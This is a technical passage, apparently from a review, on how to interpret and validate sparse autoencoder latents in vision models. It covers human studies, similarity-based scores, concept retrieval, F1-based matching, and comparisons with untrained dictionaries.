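The least activating images can be less informative for an SAE latent than for a channel. A channel can have strongly negative values, and the images with the lowest values may have something in common. An SAE latent in a TopK or JumpReLU dictionary is exactly zero on nearly every image, so its "least activating" images are an arbitrary selection. Most of them will look nothing like the examples, so people can easily reject them. A harder test of a supposed "red" latent would pair a red bus that activates it weakly with an orange bus that doesn't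 activate it.

The number of participants limits what we can conclude about a single latent. With 30 answers, guessing would give 20 or more correct answers about 5% of the time, so 20 is the lowest score we could reasonably distinguish from guessing. But if we tested all 18,432 latents of a dictionary and everybody guessed, about 900 would still reach that score. Latents that pass therefore need a second test with new people and new photographs.

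Such a test would also be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the dictionary of 18,432 latents would take about 550,000 responses and cost around $65,000.

### Judging which examples look more alike

Some studies of SAE latents have used a simpler task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues ran a user study to test whether their MonoSemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar a latent's activating images are, agrees with human judgement. Each question showed the 16 top-activating images for each of two units side by side and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

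There were 1,000 questions and 71 participants. The units came from two kinds of SAE on CLIP, from an SAE on the similar model SigLIP, and from CLIP's own neurons. People chose the unit with the higher MS 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The appendix has a full breakdown, with 100% instead of 93.5% for the largest differences:

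| Difference in MS | Number of pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

Choosing at random would produce 56% or more on 126 pairs about one time in ten, so this study gives no good evidence that MS can rank two latents with similar scores. Someone looking for the best "red" latent will often have several close candidates. If two of them score 0.62 and 0.57, picking the first is not much better than picking at random.

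The overall figure of 79% also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They included roughly equal numbers from most of the bands, whereas pairs drawn at random from one dictionary would mostly have small differences in MS. In the Matryoshka SAE four times as wide as CLIP's last layer, MS has a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores were normally distributed, about 29% of random pairs would differ by less than 0.1, and the agreement rates in the table would give an overall figure of about 69%.

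A score may agree poorly with people because they can't tell which of two sets of images is more uniform, in which case no score can reliably match their answers. We could check this by measuring how well the participants agree with one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on 70% of two-way questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa near zero on the close pairs would show that those sets of images are hard to compare.

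The size of the difference that people notice also depends on the encoder used to compute MS. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP, a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 gave 81% agreement, compared with 66% with DINOv2. Anyone using a rule such as "ignore differences below 0.2" would therefore have to specify the encoder.

Even perfect agreement would only show that MS matches judged similarity, because participants in this study never had to predict a latent's response to a new image. A latent for one model of bus would probably score higher than a perfect latent for "red" on both MS and judged similarity, but the "red" latent might be just as predictable once somebody had noticed the colour.

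*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares a wider set of computed measures with human perception. These include scores for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they have several distinct meanings. The second score would be useful for a latent that responds to both red cloth and dogs' ears.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small blinded study on 100 latents from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE, which they trained on the vision model DINOv3. Their method, EnergyDPS, generates images with a diffusion model and adjusts each denoising step to raise the latent's activation. It aims to produce an image x with probability proportional to

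$$p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where p(x) is how likely the image is under the diffusion model, s(x) is the latent's activation and β sets the strength. With β = 0.5, an image with an activation of 4 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to an image with an activation of 0. Unlikely images stay unlikely unless their activation is high enough to compensate, which should keep the results looking natural.

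Four people and two AI models each saw sets of four generated images, described what the images had in common, and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the shared concept was. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for images generated with EnergyDPS, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two older methods. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also varied the least.

The published ratings don't include a set of ordinary top-activating photographs, the baseline that beat synthetic images in 2020, so we can't tell whether the new images would help people more than photographs do. Participants also had to rate and describe, not predict. A second group could easily be added to read the descriptions and try to choose which of two new photographs activates the latent. A description that sounded clear but was wrong would then get a low score.

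### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing people is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the two-alternative test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. For each of the two test photographs, its program finds the most similar of the nine top examples. It then picks the photograph with the closer match.

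Klindt and colleagues checked the program against the human answers from the 2023 experiment. For the early layers of the network ResNet-50, its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse on later layers, perhaps because they respond more to whole objects, which can look quite different from one photograph to the next. They called the measure a good first proxy and restricted most of their further analysis to an early layer.

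In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements of pairs of images. (An earlier workshop version has the title *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).) Let s(q, E⁺) be the average similarity of a test photograph q to the strongly activating examples, and s(q, E⁻) its average similarity to the least activating ones. The photograph's preference for the first group is:

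$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit and q⁻ the one that doesn't, the estimated probability of a correct choice is:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such pairs. The paper gives α as 0.16, but this can't be right if α multiplies the bracketed term. DreamSim similarities are cosines, so that term can't exceed 4 and p couldn't exceed 0.65, yet the published scores reach 0.99. Presumably the code divides the term by 0.16 instead.

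Suppose the activating photograph has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 to the two groups of examples, and the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) = 0.3, Δ(q⁻) = −0.1 and the bracket is 0.4. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and p is about 0.92.

The score correlates strongly with human accuracy, at 0.80 across individual units in the 2023 data. The human figures are noisy because each unit had only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even perfect predictions would reach only 0.82. They also used the score to predict human accuracy in advance. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the human test with 236 new participants. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high group and about 0.6 for the low group. Human accuracy was close to these values, and the correlation across units was 0.85.

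This is much stronger validation than the earlier program had, and it made large comparisons possible. Across more than 70 million scored units in 835 networks, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

However, the result also raises doubts about what the easy test measures. MIS uses only the similarity between images, without any idea of what a unit detects. If that is enough to predict human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, people may also be matching appearances. The 2023 instructions encouraged this by asking which group of examples a photograph fitted better. With extreme photographs, the two-alternative test may therefore show little more than whether people can match similar images. The versions with occlusions or weaker activations are more informative, and people did badly on them.

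Zimmermann and colleagues also used MIS to compare a network's neurons with the latents of two kinds of SAE, and this exploratory analysis found no systematic difference. That seems to contradict SAE latents' large advantage on MS. A likely reason is that neurons score low on MS partly because they are always on, whereas MIS uses only images from the extremes of activation, where a neuron's images may look as uniform as a latent's. If SAE latents are easier to understand than neurons, the difference should appear at moderate activations, and a two-alternative test with photographs from that range could detect it.

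## How is a latent found for a named concept?

People often start with a concept, such as "red dress", and have to find the matching one in a dictionary of 18,432 latents. One solution is to place every latent in a space that also contains text, then search for the latent nearest to the phrase.

### Placing latents and text in the same space

A latent's decoder direction can't serve as its position for comparison with a phrase, because the direction belongs to the space of the model under study. In the dictionaries of Xu and colleagues, the cosine similarity could be computed, because decoder directions and SigLIP 2 embeddings both happen to have 1,152 numbers, but the result would be meaningless. Some latent would still rank first, since even among 18,432 random directions in 1,152 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity to any given phrase is about 0.12.

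Xu and colleagues therefore go through the images. They embed each of latent i's 64 top-activating patches, $P_{ij}$, with SigLIP 2's image encoder $E_V$ and add up the embeddings, using the activations $a_{ij}$ as weights. The result is the latent's visual centroid:

$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\, \nu(E_V(P_{ij}))\Big), \qquad \nu(u) = \frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

Suppose a latent activates on only two patches, with activations of 3 and 1 and embeddings of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of the embeddings, weighted by activation, is (3, 1). Scaling it to length 1 gives the latent's centroid, (0.95, 0.32). The phrase "red dress" has an embedding in the same space, so we can compare it with the centroid. The search uses the centroid, but any later steering uses the latent's decoder direction. According to Xu and colleagues, SemanticLens, a tool for searching a model's components, also represents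 each component by the pooled embeddings of the image regions that activate it most.

A centroid hides how varied the patches are, and the scaling even favours latents with mixed examples. An average of dissimilar embeddings is short, so it has to be stretched more to reach length 1. With equal activations and a coherence of c (measured with SigLIP 2), the average has this length before scaling:

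$$\|\bar{e}_i\| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{64} + \frac{63}{64}\,c}$$

The centroid's similarity to a phrase is the patches' average similarity to that phrase divided by the length of the patches' average embedding before scaling. Suppose two latents have coherence 0.9 and 0.6, and the patches of each have an average similarity of 0.10 to "red dress". Their centroids score 0.105 and 0.128, so the latent with the more mixed examples ranks higher. Comparing the phrase with the unscaled averages would give both latents 0.10.

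### Direct and contrastive retrieval

The phrase "red dress" names both an object and an attribute. Somebody who wants to recolour a dress needs a latent for the attribute, but the nearest centroid may belong to a latent for dresses. Xu and colleagues compare two rules. Direct retrieval uses the embedding t(q) of the full query, and contrastive retrieval first subtracts the embedding of a reference query, such as "dress":

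$$r_{dir} = t(q), \qquad r_{con} = \nu\big(t(q) - t(q_{base})\big)$$

Both rules then pick the latent with the highest similarity:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; r \cdot v_i$$

In a two-dimensional example, the first number stands for "dress" and the second for "red". The query "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and the reference "dress" is (1, 0). Subtracting the reference from the query gives (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1.

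| Query used | Dress latent (0.98, 0.2) | Red latent (0.2, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Contrastive: (−0.32, 0.95) | −0.12 | 0.87 |

Direct retrieval picks the dress latent, and contrastive retrieval picks the red latent. On average, contrastive retrieval also moves the edited region closer to the target phrase.

The contrastive query has a negative first number, so it lowers the scores of latents that resemble "dress". For example, a third latent at (0.8, 0.6) responds only to red dresses. Direct retrieval gives it a perfect score of 1, but contrastive retrieval gives it 0.32, far below the red latent's score. Contrastive retrieval is therefore useful for finding a latent for "red", but direct retrieval is better for finding one for red dresses.

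Xu and colleagues use the plain object as the reference when the starting picture's prompt leaves the attribute open, and add the competing attribute when the prompt specifies one. To make a rose bloom, for example, their target query is "rose in full bloom". The reference is "rose" if the prompt asks for a single rose in a garden, and "rose bud" if it asks for a closed bud.

A reference with a competing attribute can cancel the object more completely. With a third number for green, "red dress" might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "green dress" (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their difference, scaled to length 1, is (0, 0.71, −0.71), which no longer penalises dresses but penalises green as much as it rewards red. A latent for red roses with their leaves would therefore score lower than one for plain red cloth. Because the choice of reference can change which latent is retrieved for the same target, anyone who reports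 a contrastive match should also report the reference.

Subtraction assumes that the encoder represents "red dress" roughly as "dress" plus "red". Xu and colleagues did not test this assumption separately, but there are cases where we should expect trouble:

- The meaning of the attribute depends on the object. Red hair is closer to orange, so "red hair" minus "hair" may not lead to the latent that makes dresses red.
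- The two phrases have nearly the same embedding. If their cosine similarity is s, their difference has length $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$, which is 0.63 for s = 0.8 but only 0.2 for s = 0.98. Scaling the shorter difference to length 1 also multiplies any accidental effect of the wording by five. "Open umbrella" and "closed umbrella" could be such a pair.
- The dictionary has no latent for the attribute alone. The search may then return a latent that has little to do with red but happens to be very unlike a dress.

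### Matching latents to a list of words

A search can also run in the other direction, from a latent to a word. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do this for the units of any vision network by comparing patterns of activation. They need only CLIP, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words:

1. They compute how well every word fits every image, which gives a table with one row per image and one column per word.
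2. They record the unit's average activation on each image.
3. They choose the word whose column best matches those activations.

Plain cosine similarity worked poorly for the third step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four scores they tried, SoftWPMI, is:

$$\text{score}(t, k) = \sum_{x} \log\big[1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

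Here p(t | x) is the probability that word t fits image x, and p(x ∈ B_k) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which image x belongs to the set of images that strongly activate unit k. An image with degree 0 contributes log 1 = 0. The last term penalises words that fit almost any image.

Suppose two images count fully. The word "red" fits them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and "photo" fits them better, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. But if "red" has an overall probability of 0.01 and "photo" has one of 0.3, then with λ = 1 "red" scores 1.79 and "photo" scores −0.92.

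Each unit in the last layer of a classifier stands for a known class, so Oikarinen and Weng could check the names their method gave those units. On a network that recognises types of places, the method named 58% of 267 units correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, an older method that needs images with a label for every pixel. Hidden units have no official names to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng rated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and judged 65.5% to be a good match.

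The quality of the assigned names depends heavily on the word list. On an ImageNet classifier, the names had an average similarity of 0.53 to the true class names when the list was 20,000 common English words, and 0.97 when the list was the class names. A poor name may mean only that the list lacked the right word.

To find a latent for "red" with this score, we would fix the word and compare latents. The penalty for common words is then the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score has no penalty for latents that fit every word. A match in both directions is better evidence, meaning that the latent scores highest for "red" among all latents in the dictionary and "red" scores highest for that latent among the 20,000 words.

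We can compare decoder directions with text in one case, when the SAE is trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder, because each decoder direction is then a vector in the space that CLIP shares with text. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained such an SAE in *Discover-then-Name* and named each latent after the word, out of 20,000, with the highest cosine similarity to its decoder direction. (Their printed formula has "arg min", but the text makes clear that they want the highest similarity.) Naming a latent this way requires no images, but it doesn't work for an SAE trained on the middle of an image generator.

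### Starting from images of the concept

If we have images that contain the concept and images that don't, we can find a latent without using the shared encoder. Xu and colleagues found a latent for nudity this way. They compared 35 generated images that people had labelled as nude with 42 that people had labelled as not nude, and chose the latent whose activation best separated the two groups, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the latent more than a random image without it.

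The chosen latent reached an AUROC of 0.980 on 118 new images of different scenes. Testing on new images was necessary because, even if all 18,432 latents were unrelated to nudity and to one another, the best of them would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on the first 77 images by chance.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applies the idea to parts of images. His method finds a group of latents for an object in the generator SDXL-Turbo:

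1. He generates 25 images for each of 20 objects and has a segmentation model, SAM 3, outline the object in each.
2. He averages each latent's activation inside the outlines and divides it by the total for all latents. A latent's score is its share on the target object minus its share on the other objects. If a latent accounts for 8% of the activation on cows and 1% on other objects, it scores 0.07 for "cow".
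3. He trains simple linear classifiers to distinguish patches inside the outline from patches outside it, using only the k highest-scoring latents. He keeps the smallest k that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that uses every latent, up to a maximum of 64.

The target in the last step is 95% of the accuracy of the classifier that uses all latents. If that classifier is 90% accurate, the smaller group needs to reach only 85.5%, although the paper's introduction describes the target as 95% accuracy.

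The outlines make it easier to separate concepts that occur together, because the grass around a cow no longer counts towards "cow". They help less with attributes, because the outline of a red dress contains both red and dress. A search for "red" would therefore need green dresses among the comparison images.

Baker mainly wanted to save computation. Selecting the latents took 27.8 trillion arithmetic operations per object, about 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. That earlier method uses the same score without outlines and generates many images to tune its settings. Baker then used the latents to remove each object from generated images. His removal score averages the share of target images that no longer show the object and the share of other images that still show their own object, so leaving every image unchanged would score about 0.5.

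ESSI scored 0.83 and SAeUron 0.85 when the strength was set automatically, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 when it was found by trial and error. That trial and error takes another 30.6 quadrillion operations, which reduces ESSI's computational advantage from a factor of 9,000 to about 8.

Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. For "human", ESSI scored 0.51 at either strength, so it removed almost nobody. SAeUron scored 0.91 and 0.87 with latents from the same dictionary, so suitable latents existed but ESSI did not select them.

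Another supervised approach is *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which argues that strongly activating images are a poor guide because they mix attributes that change together, as when a smile alters the mouth, cheeks and eyes. *CASL* trains a linear map that turns latents into a change in the generator's internal state, using 1,000 real images per concept and a CLIP-based measure of whether the picture has moved towards the concept. It then selects the latents with the largest weights in the map.

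But the map adds its own vectors, which differ from the latents' decoder directions, so a successful edit is only weak evidence that a latent's own direction produces a smile. In Baker's comparison this method scored about 0.50, though he ran it on a different generator and a wide range of objects.

The last approach uses pairs of generated images. Xu and colleagues describe RIEBench as comparing the latents' activations while the model generates a source picture and a target picture. For example, we might use the same noise to generate a woman in a green dress and then in a red one, and pick the latents whose activation in the dress rises most. This is awkward for editing because we must already have the target picture, but that isn't a problem if we only want to know whether a latent corresponds to red.

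But the two pictures may differ in more than colour. In SANA-Sprint, changing the prompt altered the area outside the target more than twice as much as steering with a single latent did, measured by LPIPS.

These approaches differ most in how much work each new concept requires:

| Approach | Needed once | Needed for each new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Visual centroids | Unlabelled images and an image-text encoder | A phrase, and a reference phrase for contrastive retrieval |
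| Activation patterns | Unlabelled images and an image-text encoder | A word or phrase |
| Decoder directions | An SAE trained on the image-text encoder itself | A word or phrase |
| Labelled images | – | Images with and without the concept |
| Outlined objects | A segmentation model and images of other objects | About 25 generated images |
| Trained map | An image-text encoder | 1,000 images and a training run |
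| Paired generations | – | A source picture and a target picture |

### When the nearest latent is a poor match

All of these searches rank the latents and return whatever comes first, even if the dictionary has no latent for the concept. In one of Xu and colleagues' dictionaries, only 373 latents were active on enough images to be searchable, yet the search still returned one for each of the 100 target concepts. Baker's method also returns a group of latents when no group reaches the accuracy target, and he suggests that some of his concepts may not have been present in every layer. A search can also miss a good latent because it was active on too few images.

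A rejection threshold would let the search return no latent. Rao and colleagues provide some evidence that this would help. They sampled latents whose decoder directions had high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned names, and asked people whether each latent's top images shared a concept and whether the name was accurate. Names were more accurate when similarity was higher, and latents with low similarity were less likely to have a recognisable concept.

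The right threshold depends on the encoder and the type of query. We can estimate it with phrases for things that are certainly absent from the image collection. Suppose we search for 200 such phrases and the best latent scores below 0.12 for 190 of them. A threshold of 0.12 would then accept about 5% of absent concepts. Contrastive queries need their own threshold, because subtracting the reference changes the range of scores.

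Thresholds can be too lenient to mean much. Oikarinen and Weng explain that Network Dissection accepts a match when the patches that most activate a unit and the patches labelled with the concept overlap by more than 4% of their combined area. If 530 patches most activate the unit, 520 are labelled with the concept and 50 are in both groups, the combined area is 1,000 patches. The overlap is 5%, so the match passes, even though more than 90% of the unit's patches lie outside the concept.

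Lanza and colleagues use ranks instead of a fixed score. They accept a description of a latent only if it is among the n descriptions in the study that best fit the latent's images. When they measured fit with CLIP, 45% of their visual descriptions ranked first and 79% ranked in the top five. Ranks are easier to compare between encoders than raw similarities, but one description always ranks first, even if none fits well.

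The margin between the best latent's score and the runner-up's is also useful. In the two-dimensional example, the margin is 0.16 for direct retrieval and 0.99 for contrastive retrieval, so a slight change in wording is more likely to change the direct result. A small margin has two common causes. If both latents score well, the concept may be split between them, and we should test them together. If both score badly, the dictionary probably has no latent for the concept. Rejecting every match with a small margin would discard the split concepts.

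Neither a threshold nor a margin can detect a mistake in the encoder. If the encoder favours shiny cloth, as in the earlier example, a latent for shine could be chosen with a high score and a wide margin. Finding that mistake requires images labelled without using the encoder.

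## Does a latent track its concept better than chance?

If people have marked which images show red, we can count how often a latent's activity agrees with their labels. We then have to compare the count with chance, because a large dictionary contains latents that agree by luck. Suppose 10 of 20 images show red, and every latent is active on each image with a probability of one half, whatever the image shows. The probability that such a latent agrees with the labels on at least 17 images is:

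$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1{,}351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.13\%$$

In a dictionary of 18,432 latents, about 24 would be at least 85% accurate by chance. Someone who looked only at the best of them would think they had found a "red" latent.

### Choosing on some images and testing on others

Latents that matched the labels by luck are unlikely to do so again on new images. On another 20 images, each of the 24 would agree with 10 labels on average, and the probability that any of them reached 17 again is about 3%. We should therefore choose the latent on one set of images and report its accuracy on another. A larger first set also makes lucky matches rarer. With 100 images, fewer than one dictionary in a hundred million would contain a random latent that agreed with at least 85 of the labels.

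The second set has to be independent of the first. If both contain photographs of the same red dress in the same room, a latent for the room can pass both tests. Splitting the images by scene, or by prompt if a model generated them, is safer than splitting them at random.

Another check requires no labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes training a second SAE on each vision model from a different random starting point, then looking for a counterpart to each latent in the second SAE. For DINOv2, 83.7% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with only 50.1% for CLIP. This threshold is loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A latent with no counterpart is a poor candidate for a concept the model itself uses, though a latent that has one may still be hard to name.

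### Precision, recall and F1

Agreement on all images is a misleading measure when the concept is rare. If 1% of images show a strawberry, a latent that is never active agrees with 99% of the labels. The usual measures therefore leave out the images where the concept is absent and the latent is silent. Let TP be the number of images where the latent is active and the concept is present, FP the number where it is active without the concept, and FN the number where it misses the concept:

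$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

P is precision, the share of images activating the latent that also show the concept. R is recall, the share of images showing the concept that also activate the latent. F1 is high only if both P and R are high.

The imaginary "red" latent sampled earlier was active on 35,600 patches, about 9,380 of them red, and inactive on about 100,000 other red patches. Its precision is 26%, its recall 9% and its F1 0.13. If we count only activations above 3, precision rises to 91%, but recall falls to 3% and F1 to 0.05. Strong activations therefore reliably indicate red, but most red patches don't produce them.

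Whether an F1 score is good depends on how common the concept is. A latent that is active on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of images with the concept, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This uninformative baseline is 0.67 for a concept in half the images and 0.18 for one in a tenth of them. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below the baseline for the more common concept and well above it for the rarer one.

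Luck matters more for rare concepts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 images show a strawberry, and each of 18,432 latents is active on 10 images chosen at random. About 16 of the latents will be active on at least two of the five strawberry images, giving them an F1 of 0.27 or more. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, the best random latents reach an F1 of only about 0.07.

### Matching a set of latents to one concept

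Klotz and colleagues use F1 to compare latents with labels in two photo collections. CUB contains photos of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern. COCO contains photos of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. The SAEs decompose one vector per image from CLIP or DINOv2, and a latent counts as active when its activation is above zero.

The simplest match for a concept is the latent with the highest F1. If the SAE has split the concept, however, each piece has low recall, and a broad, imprecise latent may win. Klotz and colleagues therefore build up a set of latents with a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

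1. Start with all the images that show the concept, and treat them as unexplained.
2. Pick the latent that best fits the unexplained images.
3. Remove the images on which it is active from the unexplained ones.
4. Treat the set as active wherever at least one of its latents is active, and compute its F1 against the original labels.
5. If F1 did not improve, discard the last latent and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of latents (three by default).

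For step 2 they recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because later latents can make up for low recall but can't undo false alarms:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Here is a small example with ten images. Images 1 to 6 show something red, and images 7 to 10 do not.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 for "red" | F0.5 for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
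| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| C | 4, 5, 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| D | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The best single latent by F1 is B, despite its three false alarms. FBMP instead selects A, which has the highest F0.5 but leaves images 4, 5 and 6 unexplained. On these three images, C scores 0.67, B scores 0.29 and D scores 0, so FBMP adds C. Together, A and C are active on images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, which raises F1 to 0.83. No latent is active on image 6, so the procedure stops. Taking the two latents with the highest individual F1 would have given B and A, which together do no better than B alone.

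The MATCHScore of a dictionary is the average F1 of these sets over all A concepts, where $y_a$ contains the labels for concept a, $S_a$ is the set matched to it and ∨ means "or":

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

The published equation has "and" instead of "or", which must be a misprint. The published algorithm and the later test on edited images both combine latents with "or". With "and", the set in our example would not be active on any image, because A and C never occur together, so it would score 0.

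Combining latents with "or" can repair a split when a concept divides into cases, such as red dresses and red buses. It doesn't suit Klotz and colleagues' example of "striped belly", which needs the stripe latent and the belly latent together. Suppose the stripe latent is active on 30 birds and the belly latent on 40, and both are active only on the 12 birds with striped bellies. Requiring both would give an F1 of 1, but FBMP would select the stripe latent alone, with an F1 of 0.57.

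One of their examples, "orange upperparts", appears to be such a case. Three of the four images that most activated the matched set showed birds that were orange underneath. The latents had captured the colour but not its position on the bird, and adding more latents with "or" can't narrow the match.

The sets are usually small. When the procedure could use up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Taking the ten best latents worked badly. For one type of SAE on COCO, it scored 0.08 when the SAE had 256 latents and 0.16 when it had 2,048, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for FBMP. These scores include the correction for chance described next. Klotz and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the original embeddings, and these fitted the labels better than FBMP did, so the vision models hold information about the concepts that the latents don't isolate.

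### Comparison with an untrained dictionary

To correct for the size of the dictionary, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, which rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore}_{trained} - \text{MATCHScore}_{untrained}$$

If a trained dictionary scores 0.45 and an untrained one scores 0.15, the corrected score is 0.30. Both searches may use sets of three latents, so subtracting the untrained score also accounts for how much trying many combinations raises the score by chance.

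An untrained SAE is a stricter comparison than pure chance. Its latents have random templates, but they still receive the vision model's embeddings, in which pictures of similar things lie close together. A random template will therefore often respond to pictures that have something in common. The untrained SAE's score includes both luck and whatever random directions can detect in a good embedding.

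The correction applies to the average over all concepts, so it doesn't tell us whether the match for "red" in particular is better than chance. For that we can shuffle the labels for "red" among the images, repeat the whole search and note the best F1. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce an F1 as high as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. Researchers have used several other controls, each of which replaces a different part of the system with something random:

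| Control | What is random | What a higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or random activations | The link between latents and images | Luck alone |
| Untrained SAE | The latents' templates and directions | That random latents would do as well |
| SAE with a frozen half | Either the encoder or the decoder | That training this half made no difference |
| SAE on an untrained model | The weights of the model under study | That the input alone explains the latents |

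In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested language-model SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. For each concept, such as the sentiment of a review, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on that latent. On one layer of Gemma 2, accuracy was 72% for a fully trained SAE, 69% with a frozen decoder and 64% with a frozen encoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

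The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for tracking, because the encoder determines when a latent is active. The SAE with a frozen encoder beat guessing by 14 points, compared with 22 for the trained SAE, so 14 points of that advantage did not require learned templates. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, which had 73,728 latents. Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because the trained SAEs were significantly better on this test in 21 of 30 comparisons.

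They also compared example images of trained and random latents at four layers of CLIP, but only by eye. At two layers, some of the trained latents showed clearer concepts, while many at the other two remained ambiguous. This comparison includes no scores, so it is much weaker evidence than the language-model results.

### Which scores fall for a random dictionary?

The same controls can test the scores themselves. If a score measures what an SAE has learned, it should fall when we replace the SAE with an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues tried this with CLIP, comparing trained SAEs of all sizes and types with an untrained TopK SAE and random activations. TAPAScore, explained below, measures how latents respond when one thing in an image changes.

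| Score | What it measures | With an untrained SAE | With random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Agreement with labels | Falls clearly | Falls clearly |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one attribute or object | Near zero | Near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the activating images | Changes little | Changes little |
| FMS | How well a predictor can read labelled attributes from latents | Changes little on CUB, falls on COCO | Changes little on CUB, falls on COCO |
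| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | Rises above the trained SAEs | Falls |

The rise in CKNNA may occur because random projections tend to preserve the distances between points. An untrained SAE can therefore keep neighbours together without having learned anything, so CKNNA can't serve as evidence that latents match concepts.

The result for MS needs more care because an average can stay the same while a few latents become much more focused, and those few may be the ones we want. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS is a score for single latents, not for whole dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, however, Pach and colleagues do suggest averaging it over a layer, so the test is not unfair.

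The set-up probably also weakened MS. Each image activates 32 latents in most of these SAEs, so in a dictionary of 128, an average latent is active on a quarter of all images, too many for them all to share a narrow concept. Every image in CUB shows a bird, so even random pairs look fairly similar. However, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reached a similar conclusion with frozen decoders, so the problem isn't limited to small dictionaries or birds. A high MS for one latent can still help find candidates, but by itself it doesn't show that the SAE learned them.

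### Predictions in place of labels

Labels are expensive to collect and cover only the concepts that annotators chose to mark. Chiaburu and colleagues use a language model instead. They cut each image into a four-by-four grid and caption every square with a captioning model. They then give the language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a latent, and it describes what the latent seems to respond to. Finally, they give it the captions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the latent and five random ones, and it predicts the latent's activation on each square. The latent's autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

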